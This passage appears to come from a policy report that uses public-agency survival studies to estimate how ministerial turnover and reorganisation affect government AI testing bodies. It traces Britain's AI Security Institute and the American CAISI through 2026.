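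This finding need not contradict the Brazilian result. The Brazilian study measured one service in the first year after turnover, in a system where the winner could replace headteachers. A national government can gain from new policies and effort even if some services suffer at first. The finding also provides little evidence about reshuffles, in which the same prime minister moves ministers around.

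Richardson and colleagues also found that, among agencies whose posts had been vacant for the same length of time, each additional leader was associated with a slightly higher rating, by about 0.1. Critics of turnover would expect the opposite. One possible explanation is that presidents were replacing weak heads, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

Liscow and colleagues measured the quality of engineers in California by how much more they earned than others with the same job title in the same year. Projects under a head at the 75th percentile of quality cost 14% less per mile than projects under one at the 25th, a saving of about $384,000 on the median project. The quality of the engineer who supervised construction made no difference on its own, because the important choices had already been made by then. Replacing a poor project head early could therefore be worth considerable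 disruption if the replacement is better.

### Applying this to AI testing

The Brazilian test-score estimate does not apply to an AI programme, because school results and safety tests have no common unit and a new British minister cannot replace a programme's head and a tenth of its specialists within the year.

The comparison between schools that the mayor ran and those the mayor did not is more useful. It suggests that a change of politician does little harm to a service whose staff stay. AI specialists, however, can easily leave without being dismissed, so the number to watch after a change of minister is how many of them leave in the following year.

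Bedasso's finding on delays probably applies more strongly to AI policy, because AI changes faster than schools do. His result on good supervision is encouraging, but the World Bank was also funding the projects it supervised, and few outside supervisors of an AI programme would also be funding it.

The idea that outsiders hold back when they expect the person in charge to leave seems to fit model access well, since companies decide how much effort to put into voluntary testing. Expected turnover is only one of several influences on that effort, as the Mythos 5.1 launch showed.

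Roughly estimating how much delay sets back the example programme requires guessing how long each new minister takes to make the decisions that are waiting, and how much of the programme's work depends on those decisions. The results below assume five changes of minister in ten years.

| Delay after each change | Share of work that waits | Work lost over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 3% |
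| 6 months | 25% | 6% |
| 6 months | 50% | 12.5% |

The assumptions of three months and a quarter of the work seem reasonable for a programme that already has its budget and staff. The last row might describe one whose funding or access agreements come up for renewal at every change. None of the rows accounts for specialists leaving or a minister closing the programme. Closure halfway through would lose half the work, so even a 10% chance of it means an average loss of 5%, more than all the delays in the first row.

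## Estimating how long a public body will last

The 10% chance of closure in the last calculation was a guess. Records of how long other public bodies have lasted allow a better estimate, although few of them cover units like the example programme. They also show that closure can mean several things, since the staff of an abolished body often carry on the same work under another name, and a body that keeps its name can lose much of its work.

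### What counts as an ending

Researchers study public bodies much as actuaries study human lives. They list every body that existed during some period, with the years when each began and ended, and calculate the termination rate, the chance that an existing body will end in a given year. The average rate is the number of endings divided by the number of agency-years, the sum of the years each body existed. Bodies still running when the records stop add years but no endings, like the ministers still in post in the earlier calculation of average tenure.

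Public bodies once seemed to last almost indefinitely because researchers relied on incomplete lists. In 1976 the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 US agencies had ended. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman had looked only at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that began and ended between those years.

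A hazard ratio compares the termination rates of two groups after allowing for other differences between them. If regulators have a ratio of 0.5 against consumer councils, a regulator is half as likely as a consumer council to end in any given year. Over many years, its chance of ending is more than half the council's, because the yearly risks add up.

Estimates depend on what researchers count as an ending. Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, include mergers and replacements as well as closures. They reason that outsiders trust a body because of its record, and a successor has to earn that trust again. When the government dissolved the Apple and Pear Research Council in 2003 and gave its work to the Horticultural Development Council, Greasley and Hanretty counted the first as ended and the second as surviving. Lewis uses a narrower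 definition that excludes simple name changes and agencies that move whole into a larger one.

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve survival studies, in which the share of bodies that ended ranged from 37% to 75%. The studies differ in the length of time they cover and in what they count as an ending. Researchers who want to know how far politicians control the state tend to count almost any change, whereas those more interested in the organisations themselves tend to count only disappearance. For an AI testing programme, what matters in practice is probably whether the specialists stay together and keep their contacts with the companies, so a merger that scattered them would count as an ending but a change of name would not.

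### British arm's-length bodies

Arm's-length bodies do public work with some independence from ministers. Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 of them from 1985 to 2008, including regulators, tribunals, grant-givers and expert committees, and 420 came to an end. The median age at ending was ten years, but this leaves out the 303 bodies that were still going. Assuming a constant termination rate, the mean life is 13.6 years (5,713 agency-years divided by 420 endings).

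The researchers expected a body's purpose to affect how long it lasts. Governments find it hard to make credible commitments, which are promises that others believe because breaking them would be difficult or damaging. A water company deciding whether to build a reservoir wants to know that the rules on prices will last, but a minister can always change them. Giving an independent regulator control of those rules helps only if ministers will not then abolish the regulator. Abolishing it would damage the government's reputation with the people it was trying to reassure, so the researchers expected regulators to last longer than bodies whose closure would worry few outsiders.

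To test this, the two researchers separately sorted the bodies by main purpose, agreeing on 76% of cases, and then settled the rest together. Regulators had a hazard ratio of 0.50 against bodies that represent interest groups, such as consumer councils. The 95% confidence interval is 0.34 to 0.75, calculated here from the paper's coefficients because the intervals printed beside the ratios are wrong. Bodies set up to provide expertise had a ratio of 0.76, with weaker evidence that they outlast representative bodies at all. An AI testing programme without regulatory powers fits this category better than it fits regulation.

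Legal form mattered about as much. Executive bodies, which usually have their own staff and budget, had a ratio of 0.54 against advisory committees (interval 0.42 to 0.70). This group included non-ministerial departments, which a board or director runs instead of a minister. Such organisations are generally larger than committees and cost more to abolish.

Greasley and Hanretty found that a body's risk of abolition did not depend on how far the current government's politics were from those of the government that founded it (hazard ratio 1.001). They measured each government's left-right position from the wording of its budget speeches. They had expected a large effect, since a British government with a majority faces few obstacles to abolishing bodies its opponents created. They suggest that parties may hold back for fear of retaliation when they lose power, or that the bodies adapt enough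 to each new government to make abolition pointless.

The governing party changed only once in the 23 years studied, in 1997, so the finding is weak evidence about elections. Right-wing governments generally ended more bodies than left-wing ones. High public debt reversed that pattern, but debt never rose above 52.5% of national income in those years and is far higher now.

### Executive agencies and new ministers

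Greasley and Hanretty left out executive agencies, which deliver services such as vehicle licensing and remain legally part of a department. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) covers these agencies from 1989 to 2012 and finds that ministers tended to close those that previous ministers had created, especially ones that attracted a lot of media attention. The researchers interpret this as ministers trying to make their mark.

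Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to end than agencies that met them, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on funding from the government's budget had some protection.

The two British studies can both be right, partly because they cover different kinds of body. Ministers lose much more by abolishing a regulator whose independence reassures investors than by reorganising a service they already control.

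The studies also tested different things. Suppose a Labour minister closes an agency that another Labour minister set up four years earlier. James and colleagues would clearly count this as a minister ending a predecessor's creation. Greasley and Hanretty's measure would show almost no political distance between the two governments, so it would not explain the closure. Ministers could therefore often close agencies out of personal ambition even if they never did so out of partisan revenge.

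Definitions and dates may also explain some of the difference. James and colleagues do not count a change of name as an ending, but they do count the end of an agency's management structure. By Kuipers and colleagues' tally, 109 of the 153 agencies in the James study ended. The study's data also run to 2012, two years after a new coalition government ordered a review of public bodies.

The example programme is closer to an executive agency than to a regulator, since the minister can close it without a vote in Parliament. It will also have about five new ministers in ten years, and AI attracts a lot of media attention. Given James and colleagues' findings, good results may not be enough to protect it.

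### The American record

Lewis compiled a list of 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended, although the paper gives the share as 62%. The average termination rate was about 3.8% a year, roughly half the British rate. Lewis's narrower definition of an agency and exclusion of advisory bodies probably account for much of the difference.

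Unlike the British researchers, Lewis found that party politics mattered. An agency's termination rate was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The rate was about twice as high when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, because a divided government is more likely to include someone who will defend the agency. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end in a given year as those created by executive action. But of the six studies in Kuipers and colleagues' review that tested the effect of a basis in law, three found that it helped agencies survive and three found no effect.

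*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) uses a revised version of the same data to examine how an agency's risk of being closed changes with age. Politicians mostly learn about an agency from its failures, which are rare, and closing one is expensive and hard to undo, so they should wait for evidence before acting. The risk should therefore start low, rise as bad news accumulates, and fall again once the surviving agencies have proved themselves.

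The data broadly fit this theory. In one model, the odds of an agency ending were about twice as high in its fifth year as in its first, and about two and a half times as high as in its ninth. In other models the peak came later, up to year twelve. An agency that has survived its first year or two is therefore not yet safe, and a ten-year programme will spend most of its life in the high-risk period.

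Carpenter and Lewis also found that budget deficits made endings less likely, perhaps because closing an agency costs money at first. Saving money was often the stated reason for a closure, but not always the main one. After Republicans won a majority, Congress closed its 23-year-old Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on scientific and technical questions since 1972. Republicans presented the closure as a saving, but many of them also resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care, an expansion that the Democratic majority had overlooked.

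### Ten years for the example programme

Suppose for now that the example programme were an arm's-length body. The 420 endings in 5,713 agency-years give a termination rate of 7.4% a year. If that rate stays constant, as in the earlier model of ministers' tenure, the body's chance of lasting ten years is 47%.

The simplest adjustment for an executive body is to multiply the rate by the hazard ratio of 0.54, which gives 4% a year and a 66% chance of lasting ten years. The interval around the ratio alone gives a range of 59% to 73% for that chance.

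However, the ratio compares executive bodies with advisory committees, so the 7.4% average is too low a starting point because it already includes many executive bodies. Executive bodies made up 42% of the agency-years and advisory committees 47%. Allowing for that mix, committees ended at a rate of about 9% a year and executive bodies at about 5%, which lowers the executive body's chance of lasting ten years from 66% to about 60%.

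| Assumption | Termination rate per year | Chance of lasting five years | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average British arm's-length body | 7.4% | 68% | 47% |
| Executive body, simple adjustment | 4.0% | 82% | 66% |
| Executive body, allowing for the mix of bodies | 5% | 77% | 60% |
| Average US agency in Lewis's data | 3.8% | 82% | 68% |

Kuipers and colleagues calculated a much lower British rate, 2.5% a year, by dividing the share of bodies that ended, 58%, by the 23 years of the study. But the average body was in the data for only eight of those years, so 2.5% is too low for a forecast.

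The figures in the table assume the risk is the same every year. If British bodies follow the American pattern, a new body faces above-average risk for much of its first decade, and the ten-year figures are somewhat too high. The table's figures also assume that each body's survival is independent of the others', but governments tend to review public bodies in batches.

In one such review, which began in April 2025, ministers asked departments to justify every public body not under direct ministerial control and considered a law to scrap several at once (BBC, *Ministers to review hundreds of public bodies*). In July 2025 the government announced that it would abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, and replace it with a single, more powerful regulator, as Turley (2025) confirmed to Parliament in *Public Sector*. Greasley and Hanretty had used Ofwat as an example of a regulator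 that exists to make a commitment believable. An abolition rate based on 1985 to 2008 may well be too low for the years ahead.

Replacing Ofwat would count as an ending, although another body will still regulate water, so counting endings can overstate how much work is lost. If work stopped completely at every ending, a programme with a 7.4% annual termination rate would lose about 30% of its ten years of work on average, far more than the 3% to 12.5% it might lose to new ministers' delays. But Lewis notes that an agency's functions usually move elsewhere when it ends. If the work continued after two endings in three, the average loss would fall to about 12%. The two-thirds figure is illustrative, and a successor would still lose some staff and time in the move.

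### Units inside departments

The survival studies mostly leave out units like the example programme, which is not an arm's-length body. Greasley and Hanretty included only bodies designed to work at a distance from ministers. James and colleagues covered agencies within departments that have their own targets and a distinct management structure. Lewis took his list from the US government's official manual, which leaves out small offices and programmes. Carroll, Bertels and colleagues (2022) noted in *Entre la vie et la mort* that studies of agency survival in several countries had not looked at units inside ministries. Their own records from France, Germany and the Netherlands show a great deal of internal change despite fairly stable totals.

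The closest evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Ministerial influence on the machinery of government* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2020) traces 2,682 directorates and sub-directorates in 12 ministries from 1980 to 2014. Dutch ministers can reorganise such units without asking parliament. In the economics ministry, for example, units for energy saving and diversification replaced a sub-directorate for mining and coal as policy moved away from fossil fuels.

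Each unit appears in the data for about five and a half years on average. Since a unit can end only once, the termination rate is at most about 18% a year. At that rate, a unit would have a 14% chance of lasting ten years.

That figure overstates the risk of closure, because the Dutch researchers counted every renaming, merger or transfer as the end of a unit. By their rules, AISI's renaming and its move to the Cabinet Office would count as two endings, though its scientists are still testing models. The true risk for a unit inside a department probably lies between the arm's-length rate and the Dutch figure, but nobody seems to have measured it.

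Changes of minister had no consistent effect on the Dutch units. The researchers found that when a minister from another party took over, the risk of reorganisation changed in eight of the 12 ministries, rising in some and falling in others. They suggest that some ministries may be better at resisting political interference. A new minister is therefore a reason to expect a decision about an internal unit, but a poor predictor of what that decision will be.

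Executive bodies are terminated less often, but a unit would need a different legal form to become one, which usually requires ministers' support and may require an Act of Parliament. The change would not necessarily make the unit last longer, since governments choose that form for work they already expect to last.

### When the body survives and its work does not

The Food Standards Agency is an example of what survival figures can leave out. Britain had a series of food scares in the late 1980s and 1990s, including salmonella in eggs and BSE in cattle. Many people no longer trusted the agriculture ministry, which had to both promote farming and keep food safe. The Labour government elected in 1997 passed a law to create an independent agency, which began work in 2000 as a non-ministerial department. It soon annoyed both ministers and campaigners by declining to support ministers' claims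 that organic food was healthier or campaigners' claims that genetically modified food was harmful.

The UK's Food Standards Agency had nearly all the features that the survival studies associate with a long life. It was a regulator with its own law, its own staff and a purpose the public understood. But soon after the 2010 election, press reports suggested that the new coalition government would disband it and split its work between two departments. The health department replied that it had made no decision, according to the trade news site Just Food.

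The agency survived, but ministers' own departments took over its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what the seller claims. Greasley and Hanretty believe that the need to keep public confidence saved the agency from abolition. Their data stop in 2008, but the agency would count as having survived 2010 under their definition and under those of James and colleagues and of Lewis.

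In 2013 investigators found horse meat in ready meals sold as beef. The National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee both linked the scandal to the 2010 changes. Nobody can show that the undivided agency would have caught the fraud sooner, but the government had moved the work involved in the scandal out of the agency.

A body can also keep all its duties but lose the means to carry them out. Carpenter and Lewis did not count an agency as ended if budget cuts had only made it ineffectual. They thought such cases were rare, and noted that deep cuts often come shortly before formal closure. An AI testing unit that lost its best testers would be in the same position.

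The Food Standards Agency is still operating, and the government is still changing its work. In the November 2025 budget, the government told it to streamline the regulation of large supermarkets, according to the agency's *future of food regulation programme*. Its officials have since assessed six options for a new regulatory model, according to Antcliffe's September 2026 *Future of Food Regulation report to the FSA Board*.

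A forecast for a testing programme therefore has to combine the chance that the body lasts with the chance that it keeps doing the work that matters. Suppose an executive body has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and, if it lasts, an 80% chance of still testing the newest models at the end. The chance that it will still be testing them after ten years is then 48%. The 80% is a guess, because none of these studies measured it.

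## Britain's AI Security Institute, 2023 to 2026

In a little over three years, AISI has worked under three prime ministers, in two host departments and under two names. This short history includes most of the changes that can happen to a programme, so it allows a first check on the estimates above.

### Who was in charge

In April 2023 the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A few weeks later Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street, who told him that AI's abilities were accelerating. The institute grew out of that meeting, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak announced the institute in November at a summit at Bletchley Park, and it took over the taskforce's work.

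| From | Prime minister | Cabinet minister responsible | AI minister | Host department | Name of the body | Its leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan | Viscount Camrose | DSIT | Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce | Ian Hogarth, chair |
| November 2023 | Rishi Sunak | Michelle Donelan | Viscount Camrose | DSIT | AI Safety Institute | Ian Hogarth, chair; Oliver Ilott, director |
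| July 2024 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle | Feryal Clark | DSIT | AI Safety Institute | As before |
| February 2025 | Keir Starmer | Peter Kyle | Feryal Clark | DSIT | AI Security Institute | As before |
| September 2025 | Keir Starmer | Liz Kendall | Kanishka Narayan | DSIT | AI Security Institute | Adam Beaumont, interim director by February 2026 |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham | Kanishka Narayan, attending cabinet | Kanishka Narayan | Cabinet Office | AI Security Institute | Henry de Zoete, director by September; Nate Burnikell, also director by November |

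The ministers' dates are firm. Narayan, for example, was a junior minister from 7 September 2025 to 20 July 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. The directors' dates are less certain. Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*. De Zoete was director by 7 September, when the chair of a parliamentary committee wrote to him in that role. The table leaves out Chloe Smith, who ran DSIT for three months in 2023 while Donelan was on maternity leave.

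### How much turnover that was

Three cabinet ministers responsible for the body left their post between April 2023 and early December 2026, a period of just over three and a half years. By the method used earlier, the average stay is about 14 months, close to the 15 months for all secretaries of state appointed since the 2016 referendum. Only two AI ministers left, which gives an average of about 22 months, and the directors' average is probably a little shorter. With two or three departures in each post, any of these averages could easily be wrong by half.

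The example programme assumed that its head would stay for three years, which now looks optimistic. Its model, which treats changes of personnel as independent, gives a 19% chance that the minister, the senior official and the head all change within two years, and about 4% within one year. At AISI all three changed in the year to September 2026. Narayan replaced Clark, the move to the Cabinet Office put different senior officials above the institute, and de Zoete took over from Beaumont. One unlikely year does not refute the model, but the new prime minister directly caused one of these changes by moving the institute, and the model leaves out that kind of clustering.

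After the three changes, the institute still had people who knew its history, so it avoided the problem the example programme was meant to illustrate. Narayan had been responsible for AISI for ten months when it moved. De Zoete was new to the director's job but had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, when the government was setting up the institute. A count of personnel changes would not capture this experience.

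The survival studies' definitions also give odd results here. If the taskforce's name changes are included, the body has ended four times under the Dutch researchers' rules and probably never under Lewis's.

### A new name and a narrower remit

Kyle announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, seven months after he became technology secretary. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's original remit under Sunak's government had included bias and misinformation.

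In the letter, Kyle also set up a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. He kept the original concern about AI systems that might cause harm without anyone misusing them. Researchers who had joined to work on that problem, or on weapons, could carry on much as before.

Kyle was the second technology secretary to oversee the institute and the first from Labour, so turnover probably made the change more likely. But it is hard to call the change a harm of turnover, because Kyle chose a priority, announced it and explained it in writing to Parliament, as a minister changing direction ought to do.

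What happened to the subjects the institute dropped is harder to establish. Kyle wrote that his department was covering bias through other schemes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. Less than a year and a half later the department no longer existed, and whoever was doing the work had to move it elsewhere.

### The end of the technology department

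Burnham took office on Monday 20 July 2026, after Starmer resigned following a Labour leadership election. Two days earlier, in response to rumours that he would close DSIT, the trade body techUK and the lobby group Startup Coalition had published an open letter asking him not to, according to The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads "don't do it" to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026). Burnham closed the department and dismissed Kendall.

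Three departments took over DSIT's work. The enlarged business department took science, innovation and the unit that invests in British AI companies. The culture department took online safety, digital government and cyber policy. The Cabinet Office took AI strategy and AISI. The Record, a cyber security news site, noted that this separated AI security from the cyber brief for the first time.

Starmer had moved one of these duties, the government's own cyber security, from the Cabinet Office to DSIT only 13 months earlier, to join up expertise (Starmer, 2025, *Machinery of Government*). The cyber and AI briefs had also needed cooperation between departments before the split. In April 2026, for example, Kendall and Jarvis signed an open letter to business leaders as ministers of DSIT and the Cabinet Office respectively (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*).

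An AI Taskforce now directs AI strategy from the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. Narayan leads the taskforce, which reports to him and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister. Vallance, who was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, also came from DSIT, where he was a minister. AISI sits in the same office as the taskforce.

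### The argument over the move

Dunlop's article for the Institute for Government is the fullest case against the reorganisation. She argued that DSIT was a rare example of a well-planned new department because it put AI next to the subjects it depends on, such as computing infrastructure and the government's digital services. The AI minister now has no authority over the Government Digital Service, which builds those services and has absorbed the government's own AI incubator. Dunlop did not think that moving AI to the centre would speed its use in public services, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was itself in the Cabinet Office. She wrote that if Burnham thought DSIT was weak, he should have backed it.

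Most of that argument is about adopting AI, not testing it. AISI needs specialists, computing power and access to models, and it could have all three without sharing a department with the Government Digital Service. Her point about the disruption of moving applies more directly to the institute.

In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, said that any organisation like the new business department would take 12 months to get going, and that "12 months is an eternity in AI", equal to three generations of the leading models. He asked for reassurance that AISI and the AI investment unit could keep up their momentum. The minister, Ruth Anderson, replied that AI would now have a dedicated minister attending cabinet and confirmed where each body was going, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

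Her answer did not dispute the 12 months or offer another estimate. But Tarassenko gave no source for the figure, and he was describing a department that had to absorb several others. AISI moved as a single unit into an existing office, so his estimate is probably too long for it. His figure of three generations a year seems reasonable, and at that rate even a three-month interruption could make the institute miss most of one.

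The government's own case rested on the prime minister's authority. Its *AI to power change at the heart of government* compared the AI Taskforce to the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020, a small team, clearly accountable to the prime minister, that obtained Covid vaccines quickly. Officials across Whitehall usually respond faster to requests from Downing Street, and a minister who attends cabinet can object to a decision before it becomes final.

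The comparison is imperfect because the Vaccines Taskforce had one goal, and anyone could see whether it had met it, while the AI Taskforce is supposed to raise growth, improve public services and spread the use of AI. The July announcement covered AISI in a single sentence about its new home. By October the emphasis had moved towards safety, and Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, linked his seat at the cabinet table to the government's duty to keep the country safe.

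Placing AISI in the prime minister's office also ties it more closely to one person. Six prime ministers have left office since the 2016 referendum, about one every 21 months. Technology secretaries have changed at least as often, but a new prime minister often reshapes the centre of government, which now includes AISI.

### Seventeen days without early access

Before the reorganisation, AISI had very good access to unreleased models. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords in June 2026 that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations to see Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that by 9 September, seven weeks after the institute changed departments, Anthropic had declined to submit its newest model.

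The cause lay in Washington, not in the reorganisation, despite the timing. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior American official said the aim was to ensure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Asked why, the official said, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

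On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between two newspaper reports. AISI went without Anthropic's model for at least 32 days, since ITPro and Ruberry had both reported it missing on 9 September. The gap may have been longer still, because Narayan named only a Google model in his statement of 12 October.

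A month is not long, but its timing mattered because testers who see a model before release can warn the company while a fault is still easy to fix. After release, they can only describe a risk the public already faces.

A more settled British government probably would not have avoided the gap. The White House gave a reason that had nothing to do with who ran AISI, and the British minister responsible had been dealing with the institute for a year. The reorganisation may even have helped to close the gap, since the prime minister now had the institute in his own office. Burnham met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September. But the request became public two days after that meeting, and the reversal came when American policy was already changing. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump's AI task force had announced on 9 October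 that developers must report security incidents. It is hard to say how much British diplomacy contributed to the reversal.

Three days after Burnham took office, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, predicted that his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities with a tenser international situation. For AISI, this prediction was more accurate than most of the warnings about the reorganisation.

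### The promised law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's planned laws, repeated the aim but listed no bill. In summer 2026, Ritchie urged the government to keep the promise in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) in November, Britain still had no legislative framework for the most advanced AI. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models for testing.

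In mid-October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). The clause is narrower than the manifesto promise because the bill is about protecting essential services, but it is the closest any government since 2023 has come to putting AISI's kind of testing into law.

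Turnover explains little of the delay to the bill. Kyle was technology secretary for the first 14 months after the election, longer than either of his successors has yet served, and no bill appeared. The cabinet minister responsible has changed twice since the bill was promised, in September 2025 and July 2026. Even if each change had stopped all work on the bill for six months, the longest delay assumed for the example programme, turnover would account for only 12 of the 29 months between the election and December 2026.

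Ministers have given other reasons. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models, and that no one country could pass such a law. The government has also had trouble agreeing on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). In his October speech, Narayan argued that Parliament's early laws against child labour achieved little until it created factory inspectors in 1833 to enforce them. On that view, the government should build up AISI before legislating, or at least while doing so.

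The loss of access that autumn supports both sides. The committee's members saw that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access. Reynolds could reply that American companies and the White House had just shown how easily they could withhold a model, and that a law might give them a reason to do it again.

Turnover could still matter indirectly. A law on AI causes problems early, such as a quarrel with Washington, and brings benefits later, so ministers with short horizons are expected to avoid it. But the delay began before Kyle's successors took office, and the fear of losing access would influence even a minister who expected to stay for ten years.

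### Damage seen and damage predicted

The best evidence against the July warnings is that the work continued. On 12 October, 12 weeks after Burnham took office, AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest models. Narayan also gave the institute new work on technical standards for Britain's G20 presidency and on plans for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm. In March, as a junior minister, he had answered a written question about the loss of control over AI systems (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), and the October plans addressed the same problem.

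The institute's research has also continued through a change of minister. In October 2026 its website featured a comparison of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the leading closed ones. The institute found that the open models' cyber abilities were four to seven months behind those of closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Detecting that change required repeated measurements, and these span the September 2025 reshuffle. They are weaker evidence of continuity through July 2026, because much of the testing must have been done earlier.

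Funding and staffing are harder to judge. The original £100 million was for the taskforce, and in 2025 the institute's website gave its funding as £66 million a year. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Burnham's extra £500 million suggests that funding is not about to fall, even if testing gets little of it. Narayan's "more than 100" staff is much the same phrase as the institute was using in 2025, and it would still be accurate if the number had fallen, for example, from 130 to 110.

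The record does show some problems from the move, mostly small ones. In July the Commons business committee asked to meet the institute, and nobody confirmed the request until September. The date then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained to de Zoete that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The summer holidays or an overloaded office could also explain the delay, but the request arrived in the month AISI moved departments, when directors were also changing.

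The split that Dunlop criticised is visible in the October plans for AI incidents, which involve AISI in the Cabinet Office, the culture department and the National Cyber Security Centre. It is also visible in the argument over legislation, where the business secretary gave the government's reasons against a bill eight weeks after the AI minister had promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Neither case proves that the split caused harm, and the government's cyber unit, which had been through two reorganisations in 13 months, still ran pilots that found and dealt with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments, as Narayan told Parliament.

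The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also reduced her role. She had helped to build the institute and was the prime minister's AI adviser. At the end of September she left both full-time posts and became the institute's vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gave personal circumstances as the reason, so the reorganisation probably did not cause her departure. Her move meant that the institute was changing its technical leader in the week when its access to new American models became a public dispute.

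The remaining predictions cannot be checked yet. Tarassenko's 12 months run until July 2027, and the staff losses after the Foreign Office merger suggest that people may leave well after the announcement. AISI's experience is also a mild test, because AI was near the top of the political agenda throughout and a prime minister who wanted credit for it had good reason to keep the institute working. A testing programme in a field that had lost political attention would have had much less help through the same reorganisation. The most useful figure for AISI in July 2027 will be how many of the specialists it employed a year earlier are still there.

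## The American AI testing centre, 2024 to 2026

AISI's American counterpart has been less stable. It has had three names since November 2023, and in 2026 three people ran it within about three months. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

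### From safety to standards

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order directs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it the same way. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute the next month at Biden's direction (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and the institute began with a budget of $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

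In its first year the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and issued draft guidance for AI developers. NIST reports that the institute also tested unreleased models jointly with AISI, and that an international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department could keep it without the order, but it had lost its political support. The institute's staff were not invited to a summit in Paris in February, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". Kelly left the same month. Soon afterwards Axios (2025) reported that the government was targeting the institute in its mass dismissal of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires. The institute was only 15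 months old, so it could have lost much of its staff.

It is unclear how many people lost their jobs, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had commented on the cuts when Fortune (2025) collected reactions. Some senior specialists stayed. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended, joined as head of AI safety in 2024 and still held that post in mid-2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

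Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). He complained that censorship and regulation had long operated "under the guise of national security". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's remit, which now emphasises "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also compares American systems with foreign ones and opposes foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

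Kyle had narrowed AISI's work in a similar way four months earlier. Both decisions followed a change of governing party, but Britain had moved left and the United States right, so party ideology probably explains only part of the shift from safety to security.

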